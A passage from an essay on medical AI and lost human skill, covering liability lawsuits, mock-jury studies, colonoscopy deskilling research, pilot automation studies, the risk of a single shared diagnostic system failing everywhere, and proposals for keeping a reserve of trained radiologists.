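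The known lawsuits mostly concern harm from using software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) recounts an Alabama case over a death. The developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), Reuters reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI. He says ChatGPT's advice kept him from seeking treatment before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him.

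Insurers may even be encouraging doctors to rely on AI less. *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a Bizcommunity trade commentary, claims that insurers hold doctors responsible for any AI conclusion they sign, and that following the AI doesn't by itself meet the standard of care. One commentary is thin evidence about the insurance industry, but its claims are consistent with human diagnosis still being the norm.

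Juries could change doctors' behaviour before judges change the legal standard of care. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave mock jurors an invented case in which a radiologist misses a bleed on a brain scan and the patient suffers permanent damage. Half the jurors sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. In a similar case about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

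When both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if jurors knew how often the AI's all-clear was wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

These cases were invented, and the jurors judged a doctor who overruled an AI, not one who never used it. But the incentive to defer to the AI is clear. Suppose an AI flags 60 scans in 1,000, and only ten of those patients have a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses 49 of the 50 false alarms and one real bleed has judged well, but she can expect a lawsuit over the bleed. If she orders more tests for all 60, she is much safer from a lawsuit, and the patients and insurers pay for them. She would keep her job, but the AI would in effect decide who gets more tests.

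Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with the same invented case. Double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but Bettelheim points out that doctors may not have time to do it.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. This is fair to doctors who can't check what the software does. But if the protection covers doctors who follow the AI and not those who overrule it, doctors will have another reason to defer to the AI.

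English law may change more slowly. Since 1957, doctors in England have generally had a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did, although since 1997 courts have also required that opinion to be logical. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) replies to Froomkin and colleagues that better statistics alone don't oblige a doctor to use or follow an AI. On this view, a duty arises only if an institution has validated the system and the doctor can understand enough about it to make an informed judgment.

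Berz is right that a doctor can't reasonably follow every program that scores well. But English courts already expect doctors who depart from established guidelines to explain why. If the national guideline body recommended an AI for reading scans, doctors who ignored it would probably face much the same pressure as American doctors.

Liability can't push people out where regulations require them to be present. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 1983 article on autopilot lawsuits, according to which a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched to manual control in a crisis. Pilots have worked under that threat for decades, but airlines can't remove them because aviation law requires a crew.

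### Students, data and the proposed remedy

The supply of specialists hasn't collapsed either. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI put some students off the specialty. But Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and that vacancies were at an all-time high. Years of predictions that AI would replace radiologists haven't ended demand for them, though machines that work alone might.

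The worry about data is clearest when equipment changes. An AI trained on images from one kind of scanner may not work on sharper images from a new one, so its developer needs people to label thousands of new scans. Sometimes the old AI can supply the labels instead. If someone photographs a mole with both the old and the new camera, the AI's diagnosis of the old camera's photograph can serve as the label for the new one. But doing the same with CT scans would expose large numbers of patients to extra radiation.

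If the AI also chooses treatments, its choices may keep people from discovering its mistakes. For example, an AI that always recommends a drug for some cancer will never produce evidence that radiotherapy works better.

Researchers can get around much of this without keeping a whole profession. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, however the doctor or the AI classified it, and a randomised trial can compare the drug with radiotherapy. Since 2019, developers have also learned to train image models mostly on unlabelled scans, so they need fewer labels. But some cancers that an AI misses take years to appear, and somebody has to suspect that radiotherapy might be better before anyone runs the trial.

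Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care to require a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. They considered letting doctors overrule the machine without liability unless they were grossly negligent, but thought this would encourage too many wrong overrides. They admit that their own solution is expensive, may put care out of some patients' reach and won't be right forever.

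Their remedy could also harm the patients it covers, since doctors who review a very accurate machine can add more mistakes than they correct. As the machine improves, the reviews provide fewer lessons and are likely to do more harm. It would be better to collect doctors' opinions without always acting on them.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

All this assumes that doctors who depend on AI get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

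A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described by Sánchez, looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI (795 colonoscopies) and 22.4% in the three months after (648 colonoscopies). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

AI may not have caused the decline, because nobody assigned patients at random. If doctors began to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones.

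A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a slightly different measure from the one used in the Polish study.

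| | Doctors | Found without AI, before | Found without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 19 | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 6 | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 7 | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, and the data are compatible with ratios from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish ratio was 0.69, below that range, so a loss that large seems unlikely in Norway.

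Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, doctors at a hospital that abandons AI could regain their skills, but doctors whose AI suddenly fails would have no time to do so, because they would have been using it the day before.

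Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians paid the AI little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it. The less experienced doctors did find more with AI, but they were still learning during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

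Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI didn't decline. On balance, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is weak. But none of these studies tests Froomkin and colleagues' greatest fear, that a generation of doctors will never learn to work without AI.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, so long experience doesn't make up for months of little manual flying.

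Stephen Casner and colleagues found a different weakness in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. These are the skills a crew would need most if the automation failed in flight.

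After an analysis found more errors in manual flying, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. It also adopted a rule, in force for existing crews since 2019, that requires airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. The crew of Air France 447 had failed to handle both problems. But checking what pilots do on ordinary flights is much harder than requiring simulator practice, and in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

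### One fault in every hospital

Skilled people matter most if a machine fails everywhere at once. Sparrow and Hatherley fear such a failure if every hospital has to buy the same best system. Froomkin and colleagues call a similar situation a "diagnostic monoculture".

Suppose a country treats a million patients a year for some illness. If doctors treat them, each patient has a one in 1,000 chance of serious harm from a mistake, and the mistakes are independent. If a single AI treats them, it normally makes no serious mistakes, but each year there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault harms a tenth of all patients.

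| | Doctors | One shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number harmed per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number harmed in a typical year | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Number harmed in the worst year in 100 | About 1,075 | 100,000 |

Although the expected harm is the same, 100,000 injured patients in a year would overwhelm the hospitals that had to treat them, and some would die for lack of care. A second opinion from the same AI would also be useless, because it would repeat the same wrong answer. Two doctors who each miss one case in ten independently would both miss only one in 100.

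Real doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent. For decades, doctors advised parents to lay babies to sleep on their fronts, which increased the risk of cot death. But a software fault can spread much faster. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and forced hospitals to cancel operations and airlines to cancel flights.

Software can also be easier to fix, because a developer can correct every copy at once, whereas changing the advice about babies took years. If the AI's fault in the example lasted a month instead of a year, it would harm about 8,300 patients, and the average would fall to 83 a year, far below the doctors' 1,000. The case for a single excellent system therefore depends on how quickly somebody notices a fault.

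### Keeping people in practice

One reply is that lost skills don't matter if machines rarely fail. Few sailors can navigate by the stars, and nobody wants to ban satellite navigation to preserve the skill. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because keeping doctors in practice could cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong about 2% of patients, doctors in practice about 5%, and doctors out of practice about 10%. The AI is unavailable for 1,000 of the hospital's 100,000 patients a year. Having doctors in practice would prevent 50 mistakes among those 1,000. But if they had to decide a tenth of the other cases to stay in practice, they would make about 300 more mistakes in those cases than the AI would have.

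That calculation changes if doctors can practise diagnosing without making the final decision. They could write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the hospital could normally act on the AI's. This would take doctors' time but wouldn't expose patients to extra mistakes.

It would also provide a way to detect faults. If the doctors in practice and the AI make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no diagnosis, they should disagree on roughly 68 patients in 1,000. If a fault raised the AI's error rate from 2% to 12%, that number would rise to about 158. Even the doctors who were out of practice would notice, since their disagreements with the AI would rise from about 116 to 196. So spotting a large fault in a machine takes less skill than doing its job. A fault that affected only a rare disease would be much harder to spot, and expertise would be most valuable in those cases.

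A second AI might do this checking better and more cheaply than a doctor who rarely diagnoses patients. It would need to make different mistakes from the first, and two systems trained on similar data may not. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Hospitals should probably use a second AI as well as people, and choose one made by another company and trained on other patients' data.

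Simulated practice can preserve some skills. Airline pilots already practise engine failures that most of them will never experience, and radiologists can read old scans with known diagnoses. But old scans don't teach anyone to recognise a new disease, and a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong. This kind of practice works best for maintaining skills that people first learned on real flights and real patients.

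Froomkin and colleagues also considered a tax on medical AI to pay for a reserve of expert radiologists. The experts would check the machines, label new data, do research and respond to emergencies. Suppose a country has 30,000 radiologists who each cost $400,000 a year, or $12 billion in total. Keeping 3,000 of them would cost $1.2 billion a year. If machines read 300 million scans a year, a tax of $4 per scan would pay for it. Each radiologist in the reserve could read 10,000 scans a year for practice, so together they would read a tenth of the total. If the machines failed, the reserve could cover only the most urgent tenth of the work, but that is much better than having nobody who can read a scan.

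A reserve of skilled pilots on the ground would help less than a reserve of doctors. If software fails in flight, a pilot at home can't help, and one at a remote station can help only if the connection works. Aviation therefore needs either a crew on board or an aircraft that can land without one. But regulators can ground a faulty aircraft, as they did with the 737 MAX in 2019, while hospitals can't delay treating strokes until the software is fixed, so medicine needs people who can take over for weeks.

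A total ban on human diagnosis would make it hard to keep a reserve of trained doctors, since few students would train for years to do something illegal. A narrower ban could let doctors record diagnoses that nobody normally acts on. It would also have to let them take over as soon as the machine failed, because a hospital couldn't wait for the law to change.
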